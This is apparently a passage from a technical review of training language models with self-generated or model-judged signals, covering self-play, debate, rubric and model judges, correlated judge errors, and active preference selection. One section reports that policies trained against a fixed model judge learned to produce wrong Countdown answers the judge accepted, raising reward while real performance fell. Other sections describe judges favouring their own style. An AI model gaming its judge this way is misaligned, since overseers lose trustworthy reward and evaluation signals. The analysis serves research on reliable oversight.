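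Few tasks come with rules or tests. An executor can't check, for example, which of two explanations a twelve-year-old would understand. Huang and colleagues concede that even R-Zero, which has no executor, depends on questions with one objectively correct answer and doesn't yet work for creative writing or dialogue. Chen and colleagues find that, for tasks of this kind, no existing substitute is nearly as reliable as execution. Self-play systems also have to select which proposed tasks are fit to train on, and the rules for scoring answers don't determine that selection.

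### Collapse under a program's verdict

Training can go wrong even when the judge is a program and the model doesn't write the tests. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive-programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. At each step the model wrote 16 programs, and each received a reward of 1 if it passed all the unit tests supplied with its problem and 0 otherwise. In one 200-step run, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

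The reward fell as the programs got worse, so this isn't reward hacking. A model that had found a way to cheat the tests would have kept its high reward while writing worse programs. Lin rules out a change of task as the main cause, since the kind of problem stayed the same, and instead blames "within-task policy over-optimization". On this account, early training strengthens useful habits that the model already has. Further training narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn reward, overwriting its broader knowledge of programming.

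Lin's explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the curves. Lin tracked how many programs passed but did not measure whether the programs became more alike. It is easier to explain why a collapsed model doesn't recover, since a batch of programs that all fail gives plain REINFORCE nothing to learn from. To see how much the starting point matters, Lin restarted training for 20 steps from three saved versions of the model. The versions from steps 50 and 100 ended at 81% and 77%, and the one from step 150 ended at zero.

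Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself did not prevent the collapse. Lin did three 50-step runs, each starting where the previous one ended, and recorded the share of programs that passed at the end of each.

| Penalty for drifting | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| KL penalty that grows from run to run | 0% | 6% | 0% |

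Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to a version that the previous run had damaged. This could explain the second and third runs but not the first, in which the penalty tied the model to its undamaged original version and the result was no better.

The size of the effect is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. The curve from 25% to 81% to zero comes from a single run, and each point reflects the model's programs for one randomly chosen problem, so the pass rate can rise just because a problem was easy. Lin also trained chains of ten shorter runs, of 20 steps each, from several random starts. In these, the pass rate fell from its highest value to its last by an average of 17.6 points under REINFORCE and 16.5 points under Group Relative Policy Optimization. No run lost more than 50 points. Some of this drop would appear even if the model did not get worse, because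 the highest of 20 noisy measurements is higher on average than the last. Random variation of about nine points from step to step would be enough to produce all of it.

Tests on fresh problems are also inconclusive. After five short runs, the model's score on one held-out set fell by about half, from 25.0% before training to 12.3%. Another set showed no such damage. Models trained in the same way scored 41.5% on it, compared with 34.2% for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. Lin warns that the two sets aren't directly comparable.

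Chen and colleagues take the study as evidence that optimisation alone can undo a model's gains, even when the reward is not at fault. The long run supports that reading but does not show how often such a collapse happens. Early stopping was the most useful countermeasure in Lin's experiments. One version ended each short run three steps after the point where the previous run had peaked, and started the next from the best saved model. After ten runs, the final pass rate was 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without early stopping, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Lin then combined early stopping with Group Relative Policy Optimization in three chains of runs. Two ended slightly higher than without early stopping. The other still passed about a third of its tests after nine runs but fell to zero in the tenth.

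## Self-play and training judged by another model

When no rule, test or proof can check a response, developers often use a second language model as the judge, which can grade an essay as quickly as an arithmetic answer. The judge's independence depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model being trained.

### Competing for a judge's preference

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can only represent preferences that fit one ranking. Suppose a policy can give three explanations, A, B and C, of why 1 isn't a prime, and its readers fall into three equal groups. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and each group chooses at random between the other pairs. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each in two thirds of comparisons. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because B would have to score above A, A above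 C, and C above B.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example of this kind to argue for a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies, π and π′, with the objective

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π's answer wins the comparison. The best policy is the one with the highest win rate against its most dangerous opponent. When both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

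In the example, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives B. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. If the first group shrank to 30.3% of readers and the others grew to 34.8% each, a reward model would score A slightly above the rest, and training without a KL penalty would produce a policy that always gives A. The equilibrium would move only slightly, to 34.8% each for A and B and 30.3% for C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to mix answers whenever no single answer wins a majority against the others, which may not suit a developer who wants consistent behaviour.

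One training step in the method of Munos and colleagues goes as follows.

1. The policy π writes an answer y to a request.
2. An opponent writes another answer, y′. The opponent is a blend of the policy and the original model μ, and gives each answer a probability proportional to π^(1−β) · μ^β.
3. The preference model estimates the probability P that people prefer y to y′.
4. A policy-gradient update uses P − ½ − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)) as the advantage. The last term is the KL penalty, with weight τ.

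If y has a 70% chance of winning, its advantage is +0.2 before the penalty. With β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1 it plays against the original model. Munos and colleagues tried several values of β on a summarisation task and had PaLM 2, a large Google model, compare the results. With β = 0.125, the policy beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Pure self-play (β = 0) won 48.9%, and training against the original model (β = 1) won 14.8%, presumably because the original soon became too easy to beat. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, because their method used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and the two may differ in quality.

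Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approximate the same equilibrium with a simpler update. The policy writes answers to each request, and an outside preference model called PairRM estimates how often each answer would beat the policy's other answers. Training then aims for

log(π_next(y)/π_now(y)) = η · (P(y ≻ π_now) − ½)

where η is a step size. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes about 22% more likely, and one that wins 30% becomes about 18% less likely.

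Training on verdicts from PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, improved a Mistral model with seven billion. After training on 60,000 requests, the Mistral model won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, a gain of more than 11 points. Performance on other benchmarks tended to fall when Wu and colleagues repeatedly applied DPO to PairRM's verdicts, but not when they used their own method. *S-SPPO* (2026), a follow-up that still uses PairRM, reports an uncorrected win rate of 30.2% for a Mistral model trained for three rounds with DPO on PairRM's choices. Self-Rewarding Language Models, whose 70-billion-parameter model judged itself, reached 20.4% after three rounds. This comparison with self-judging is rough because the starting models differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone.

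These games are harder to solve than the usual objective. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the min-max problem as the drawback of dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard iterative methods can explore so little that their losses grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, and proposes a version that explores deliberately.

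In a preference game, the judgement still comes from the preference model. If PairRM ranks a tidy explanation that ends in 78 above a clumsy one that ends in 77, the equilibrium policy will give 78. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which answers it was trained on, but they concede that this holds fully only with unlimited data. A fixed preference model can therefore become outdated too.

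### Language Self-Play

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, have the model write the requests as well. One model plays both the proposer, which they call the Challenger, and the Solver. An outside reward model supplies the score R, and the two roles pull it in opposite directions:

min over Challenger, max over Solver of E[R(request, answer)]

The Solver answers each request several times, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that request. The Challenger's advantage for a request is the average score over all requests minus the average for that request. If three requests have average scores of 2, 4 and 6, the Challenger gets +2, 0 and −2, so it learns to write requests that the Solver handles badly.

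The game doesn't require requests to be sensible. After 500 training steps, a sample request was for an explanation of how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The Solver's published answer gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times. In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense.

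The choice of reward model mattered a lot. With an older one from the OpenAssistant project, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this helped the user. Scores from that model rose under every training method without any matching gain on AlpacaEval. Kuba and colleagues switched to a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which proved reliable. But both this model and the policy are built on Llama 3.2 3B, so much of what they learned is the same, even though the reward model was also trained on outside preferences.

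On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original model would win a third of its comparisons with itself, lose a third and tie a third. After self-play, the model won 40.6% of its comparisons with the original, while a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Self-play after that training raised its win rate to 43.1%. Win rates don't show how many of the other comparisons were ties, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. The second round of training raised the win rate on open-ended conversational questions from 28.7% to 46.3% but lowered it on a set of typical chatbot requests. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports gains in mathematics and coding.

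### Debate

A judge may know too little to evaluate an answer but still be able to follow an argument about it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend different answers and a judge names the winner. Only one copy can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, a single model argued for its answer without an opponent.

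*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests the idea on questions about short stories. Each debater has the story and argues for one of two answers, while the judge, another language model, has only the debate. DPO then trains the debater to make winning arguments. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it, and the judge's answers became more accurate.

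The paper compares debate with consultancy, in which a lone model argues for one answer. The judge sided with the untrained consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 50% of the time. The consultant became more persuasive, but these rates don't show whether the judge became more accurate. If consultants defend the right answer half the time, a perfect judge and one guessing at random would both side with them 50% of the time. What the debaters learned carried over better to GPT-4o, a judge without special training, than what the consultants learned, which makes it less likely that the debaters had merely found weaknesses in one judge.

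Debate doesn't make the judge's errors independent. Suppose the question is the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. If one debater must defend 77 and the other 78, the first has a strong incentive to look up the definition of a prime, and will probably find it. But if the two answers are 78 and 75, and both debaters are copies of a model that counts 1 as a prime, neither is likely to point out the mistake. The judge must also recognise the better argument. If it counts 1 as a prime whatever the debaters argue, it will reward the one who defends 78, and training will then produce better defences of 78.

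### Graders with written principles

People can also write down what they want and leave the grading to a model. In Constitutional AI, an approach from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to choose the better of two answers. These choices replace human choices in training a preference model. Rubrics work similarly, except that the model checks an answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points.

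People supply the principles, but the grading model decides whether each answer meets them. It can learn something about the developer's aims from a principle such as "prefer the explanation that a twelve-year-old could follow", but it still has to judge what a twelve-year-old could follow. Nobody checks that judgement unless people also grade a sample of the answers.

Kuba and colleagues used a rubric to stop their game from degenerating. The original version of the policy scored each request and answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, and both roles received the score as extra reward. Two criteria require the request to have an identifiable task and a clear, specific instruction. The other five cover whether the user will understand the answer, whether it addresses a significant part of the question, whether it covers the core usefully and completely, whether it is well written, and whether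 the user will probably like its form and style. The rubric made long training runs possible. No criterion directly tests whether the answer is true, so the answer about the submarine could earn most of the points despite its error about pressure.

More explicit criteria can help, but they don't make judges err independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model that graded from the same rubrics, even when the language models reasoned at length. The vendors' more expensive models did the same. The paper's data can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading, and conventions that the human graders followed but the rubric left out. A better rubric would help if the cause is unwritten conventions, but probably not if it is shared training.

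### Judges that favour their relatives

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it more highly than other text. Researchers often use a different model as the judge to avoid this bias, but judges also overrate writing from models that resemble them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested how nine judge models graded other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy and how far their mistakes overlapped. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly justified, because the more similar models were often more accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from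 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

Resemblance can also come from training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the same model writes a student's training examples and judges the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They then fine-tuned one copy of a student model on each set of answers and had the same three models judge the students against each other.

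The leakage score measures how much better a student does under its own teacher than under the other student's teacher. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons under GPT-4o and 40% under Gemini, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this figure for the two students. For students based on Mistral 7B, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased, because the score would also be zero if both judges had the same unfair preference.

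Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the judge and the student, using GPT-4o and Gemini and their relatives.

| Connection between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training examples | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant model from the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
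| The judge only chose between pairs of answers, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

A judge's bias can therefore persist through an intermediate model, which makes it hard to trace when developers don't disclose their training data. The bias was much weaker when the judge had only chosen between answers. A developer who wants to evaluate a policy with the same model that trained it is therefore better off if that model never wrote any of the policy's training examples.

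The bias seems to work largely through style. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, one pair's leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. The effect on real leaderboards is less certain. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, whose judge is related to their teacher, than on a leaderboard with human voters, but three models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

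### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging over several judges cancels mistakes only when the mistakes differ. If n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and r is the correlation between any two of them, their average error has a variance of σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent judges would reach the same variance with a panel of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, which is 2 here.

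In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had been just as accurate individually but had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a developer needs known answers to find out which judge is best.

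Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason before answering increased the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges. By the same formula, ten human labels were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent ones, so people also shared errors, but less than the models did.

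Some of these questions are ambiguous, and the human majority may not always be right. These problems can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The correlation is also an average over one kind of task, so the same panel might be worth, for example, five judges on grammar and one on prime numbers.

Choosing judges from different companies reduces their shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kim and colleagues found similar overlaps between unrelated models. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Two models from different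 companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

Kim and colleagues also found that a judge that grades against its own answers underrates models better than itself, because it marks a right answer wrong whenever its own is wrong. This matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because a policy that begins to surpass the judge loses reward on the questions where it has improved.

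### Accuracy against diversity

A more accurate judge may be a better choice than a more different one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study cases in which two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

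Suppose the policy accepts 30% of false claims, the judge accepts 20%, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 12.6% of false claims. If an equally accurate judge from another model family lowers ρ to 0.26, this overlap falls to 10.8%. Halving the original judge's error rate to 10% while ρ stays at 0.36 lowers it to 7.9%.

These two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between families, using 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than between them (8.9%). The probes shared fewer errors than the models' written answers, 9.1% against 13.3%,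 but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same one. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for shared errors, because models can also be wrong without contradicting themselves. For example, two models that both count 1 as a prime and both reject 77 would pass the check. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone revealed at least 11%.

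Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on known cases to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%. All these figures come from models that judged fixed claims separately. Errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers.

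### Judges under training pressure

All of these measurements describe judges that nobody is trying to exploit. *Self Rewarding Self Improvement* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained policies directly against a model judge and used a separate program, which had no influence on the reward, to track how often the judge's verdicts were right. The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which numbers are combined with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, for example, (7 × 3) − 2 is a solution. The policy was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge was an unchanging copy of the same model. The judge saw only the final answer, so the policy couldn't sway it with an explanation.

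Simonds and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the judge. The judge did not learn during training, but the policy's answers changed. At first, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every set of instructions. As training continued, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted under three of the four sets, so its reward rose while its real performance got worse. Under the most explicit instructions, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as when the program supplied the reward. Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, yet this small judge failed at it until the instructions were written to address known exploits.

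Steady errors did much less harm. On simple integration problems, the same judge passed about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, which gives J = 0.8 by Gupta and Joshi's measure. The policy kept improving, although the share of wrong answers that passed rose slowly. When the policy also practised on problems it generated itself, it scored 43% on an entrance exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student calculus competition, an 8% improvement. Its score then levelled off, probably because the judge had stayed the same.

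GPT-4o was a more reliable judge. Its verdicts depended much less on the wording of its instructions and stayed in line with mathematical correctness as the policy trained. The policy in this test, a stronger Qwen model, scored 50% on the MIT exam before training and 67% afterwards. GPT-4o scored 42%, so it improved a policy that was already better than it at solving the problems. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four. The score was still rising when Simonds and colleagues stopped training because of the cost, so the experiment shows only that GPT-4o remained reliable for the length of that run.

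Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger judge should overlook fewer errors, but a stronger policy should be better at finding the errors the judge still overlooks. Simonds and colleagues leave open which ability grows faster. The trend in *Great Models Think Alike* is concerning because it implies that the strongest judges and the strongest policies will tend to have the same weaknesses.

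### When a second model adds information

The GPT-4o result suggests that, despite these warnings, a judge can help without being fully independent, or even better than the policy overall, if it gets some things right that the policy gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* offers further evidence from experiments in which a larger student model learned from a smaller supervisor's labels. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students went from 75.1% accuracy before training to 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors.

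Students gained more where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Students trained on the supervisor's labels also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but that students trained on true answers got wrong. The paper attributes this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. The correlations don't prove that differing mistakes caused the gains, but they fit the idea that a judge is useful when it supplies information the policy lacks.

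A judge's overall accuracy can't establish this, because it doesn't show how often the judge accepts the mistakes the policy actually makes. In the example above, with ρ at 0.36, the judge accepts 20% of all false claims but 42% of those that the policy accepts. Suppose it also accepts 90% of right answers, and a developer uses it to filter rollouts from many problems like the primes exercise, where ten rollouts end in the wrong answer and four in the right one. On average, the judge accepts 4.2 wrong rollouts and 3.6 right ones per problem, so the policy still learns mostly from mistakes. If the judge's errors were independent of the policy's, it would accept only 2 wrong rollouts per problem and the same number of right ones.

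A developer who uses a second model as the judge has to show, on a sample with known answers, that it rejects the wrong answers the policy gives most often. The developer has to repeat this test during training, because the policy in the Countdown experiment began to exploit the judge's weaknesses only later in training. The developer also needs to know whether the policy, or any model that taught it, was trained on the judge's writing, because the judge might then be rewarding its own style.

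Simonds and colleagues suggest giving the judge tools that the policy lacks, such as the ability to run code. Such tools can bring in information from outside both models, although a judge that writes its own program can build its errors into the program.

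## Choosing which examples people are asked to judge

Training on human preferences requires thousands of human verdicts, and a developer who trains with a model judge still needs some to check the judge. Because people can read only so many answers, active learning has the system choose the comparisons from which it should learn most. The usual alternative is to pick comparisons at random.

The system usually uses the model's own estimates to choose which examples people judge, so the choice is a self-generated signal. The person's verdict is still independent, because how the system picked a pair doesn't determine which answer the person will prefer. A poor choice doesn't make a wrong answer right, but it wastes a label and can leave a mistake uncorrected. For example, people's verdicts won't correct a model that counts 1 as a prime if the system never asks them about prime numbers.

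### Rules for picking a comparison

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks pairs for which the reward model predicts a close to 50% chance that a person prefers answer A. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that the reward model was trained on too little data or that the two answers are equally good. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which a user asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The reward model can learn from a verdict on "positive" and "Neutral.", but its prediction for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." should stay near 50% no matter how many verdicts it is trained on.

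Training several reward models on the same verdicts, from different random starting points, helps separate these cases. The models tend to agree where the verdicts are enough to determine the answer and to disagree where they aren't. Training several full-sized models would take a lot of compute, so Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, attached ten small networks to one language model, each giving its own score. Asghari and colleagues later used 100, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

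The expected information gain turns this disagreement into a number. If K reward models predict probabilities p₁ to p_K that a person prefers A, and p̄ is their average, then

gain = H(p̄) − (1/K) · Σ H(p_k), with H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. The gain is the part of that unpredictability due to not knowing which reward model is right. The table shows three cases with five reward models.

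| Predicted chances that a person prefers A | H of the average | Average of the H values | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 bit |
| 0.5 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 from all five | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the first case, the verdict helps to decide between the models. If all five were equally credible beforehand, a verdict for A would raise the combined credibility of the two that predicted 0.9 from 40% to 72%. In the second case, all the models assign A a probability of 0.5, so neither verdict would change their credibility.

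In the third case, the reward models all confidently predict that people prefer A. A human label would be wasted if they are right, but it is most needed if people actually prefer B. The rule gives the label a value of zero either way, because it calculates that value from the models' own predictions. It therefore never selects a comparison that all the models confidently get wrong. This is a serious problem because reward models built on the same language model are likely to share some errors.

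A simpler rule, called infomax, picks the pair on which the models' predictions vary most. It has the same limitation. Dwaracherla and colleagues also point out that infomax can use up labels refining the score of an answer that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best, so an answer that no reward model ranks first is almost never chosen for comparison. The system draws a reward model at random and takes the answer it ranks first, then keeps drawing until a model ranks a different answer first. A person then compares the two answers. If six of ten reward models rank answer A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first, the person compares A and B 71% of the time, A and C 22% of the time, and B and C 8% of the time.

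These rules need a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't use. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two measures computed from the policy itself. The first is the entropy of the policy's answers to a prompt, which is high when the policy could answer in many ways. The second, preference certainty, is the gap between the rewards that DPO implies for the two answers in a pair. The method selects pairs with a large gap, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

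The reason is that DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the policy implies a 95% chance that people prefer A, a judgment for B changes the policy 19 times as strongly as a judgment for A. The certainty rule can therefore expose confident mistakes, and Muldrew and colleagues found that it did select many pairs that the policy ranked confidently but wrongly. It also selects pairs that the policy ranks correctly, so it should help most while confident predictions are often wrong.

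Researchers are still revising the rules for choosing examples. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that standard criteria from experimental design don't suit preference learning, and they propose a method with a guarantee on the number of labels it needs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty after each verdict. They report better sample efficiency than other Bayesian methods, but they tested on control tasks, not language models.

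### Label counts in the early experiments

In the 2024 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and each selection rule picked two of them for comparison. The verdicts were used to train a reward model, which then chose the best of 100 answers to each new prompt. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many verdicts to match the performance of random pairs after 30,000 verdicts. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind.

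One prompt shows how an uncertainty estimate can help. The simulated rater chose one of two answers 57.5% of the time. A system with a single reward model came to favor the other answer and never corrected the error. The system with ten reward models also favored the wrong answer at times, but its uncertainty estimate stayed high enough for it to keep exploring, and it ended with the right preference.

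A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro made the choices in place of human raters. It agreed with human choices about 75% of the time on its test data. The saving could be smaller with human raters, who may be least reliable on the close comparisons that some selection rules tend to pick.

Muldrew and colleagues used far fewer labels, which they added in batches of 128, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one task, a model with 774 million parameters completed film reviews in a positive tone. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reviews to the untrained model's, averaged over nine runs.

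| Labels | Random pairs | Entropy | Certainty | Entropy and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |

The rules made no difference in the first batch because, under DPO, every answer's implied reward is zero before training, so there were no gaps to compare. After that, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random choice did with 768. Entropy alone hardly helped. In a second task, summarising Reddit posts, choosing by certainty gave a win rate of 60% with 512 labels, compared with 56% for random choice.

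In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) note that earlier Bayesian methods had given disappointing results on human preference data. Their method selects uncertain comparisons but spreads them over different kinds of prompts, so that a batch doesn't repeat the same question many times. It needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two widely used human preference datasets. The variety probably matters because reward models are often uncertain about a whole group of similar prompts, and a few judgments from the group may resolve most of that uncertainty.

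### Fewer but better labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how Google applied active learning to content classification. A language model first labels a large pool of items with few or no examples to guide it. A clustering program then finds closely similar items that the model labelled differently. Human experts label only these confusing cases, the developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels, and the cycle repeats.

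Over five or six rounds, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowdworker labels, a reduction of roughly 220 to 400 times. Agreement between a 3.25-billion-parameter model and the experts rose by 55–65%, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance. The figure of 10,000 in the title refers to production systems.

The method changed who labelled the items as well as which items they labelled, so the result doesn't show how much the selection contributed. A comparison with expert labels on 450 randomly chosen items would separate the two effects. Combining selection with expert raters still makes sense, because crowdworkers probably make more mistakes on borderline items than on typical ones, and needing fewer labels makes experts more affordable.

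A selection method can also choose who judges each comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that send a comparison to the annotator whose expertise should be most useful. For example, someone with mathematical training would see explanations of prime numbers, and a teacher would judge whether a twelve-year-old could follow them. According to the same review, many selection rules rely on local approximations of the reward model, but nobody has fully studied how accurate those approximations are for deep networks.

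### When random choice does as well

Results from 2026 conflict on whether active selection is worth the trouble. Asghari and colleagues achieved the largest saving, tenfold, by combining fresh answers with selection. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 answers, giving 120 possible pairs, and the system selected for judging the pair on which its 100 small networks disagreed most. A version that picked two of the 16 at random did worse, so selection seems to account for part of the saving.

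In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no advantage in active selection over random choice. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO on fresh answers, and compared random pairs with pairs selected by the combination of entropy and certainty that Muldrew and colleagues had used. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and the prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following. Selection did not consistently improve win rates. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B did worse with selected pairs than with random ones. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

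Selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, and results varied greatly between runs. With selected pairs, the scores stayed about the same. Selection apparently prevented an occasional collapse, although it did not improve the win rate.

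Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned most of what alignment training teaches, and that their fresh answers are informative enough without further selection. This could explain why the rule worked in 2024 and not in 2026. Muldrew and colleagues used older models with fewer than a billion parameters and only a few hundred labels, so the models had more to learn from each label. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which doesn't measure disagreement between reward models. Their result therefore doesn't contradict that of Asghari and colleagues, who also used each verdict to improve a reward model that then scored many other answers.

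*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules under the same conditions. Thirty open models answered each prompt, a rule picked two answers, and a language model judged them. The researchers used the resulting preferences to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy.

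| How the system picks the pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
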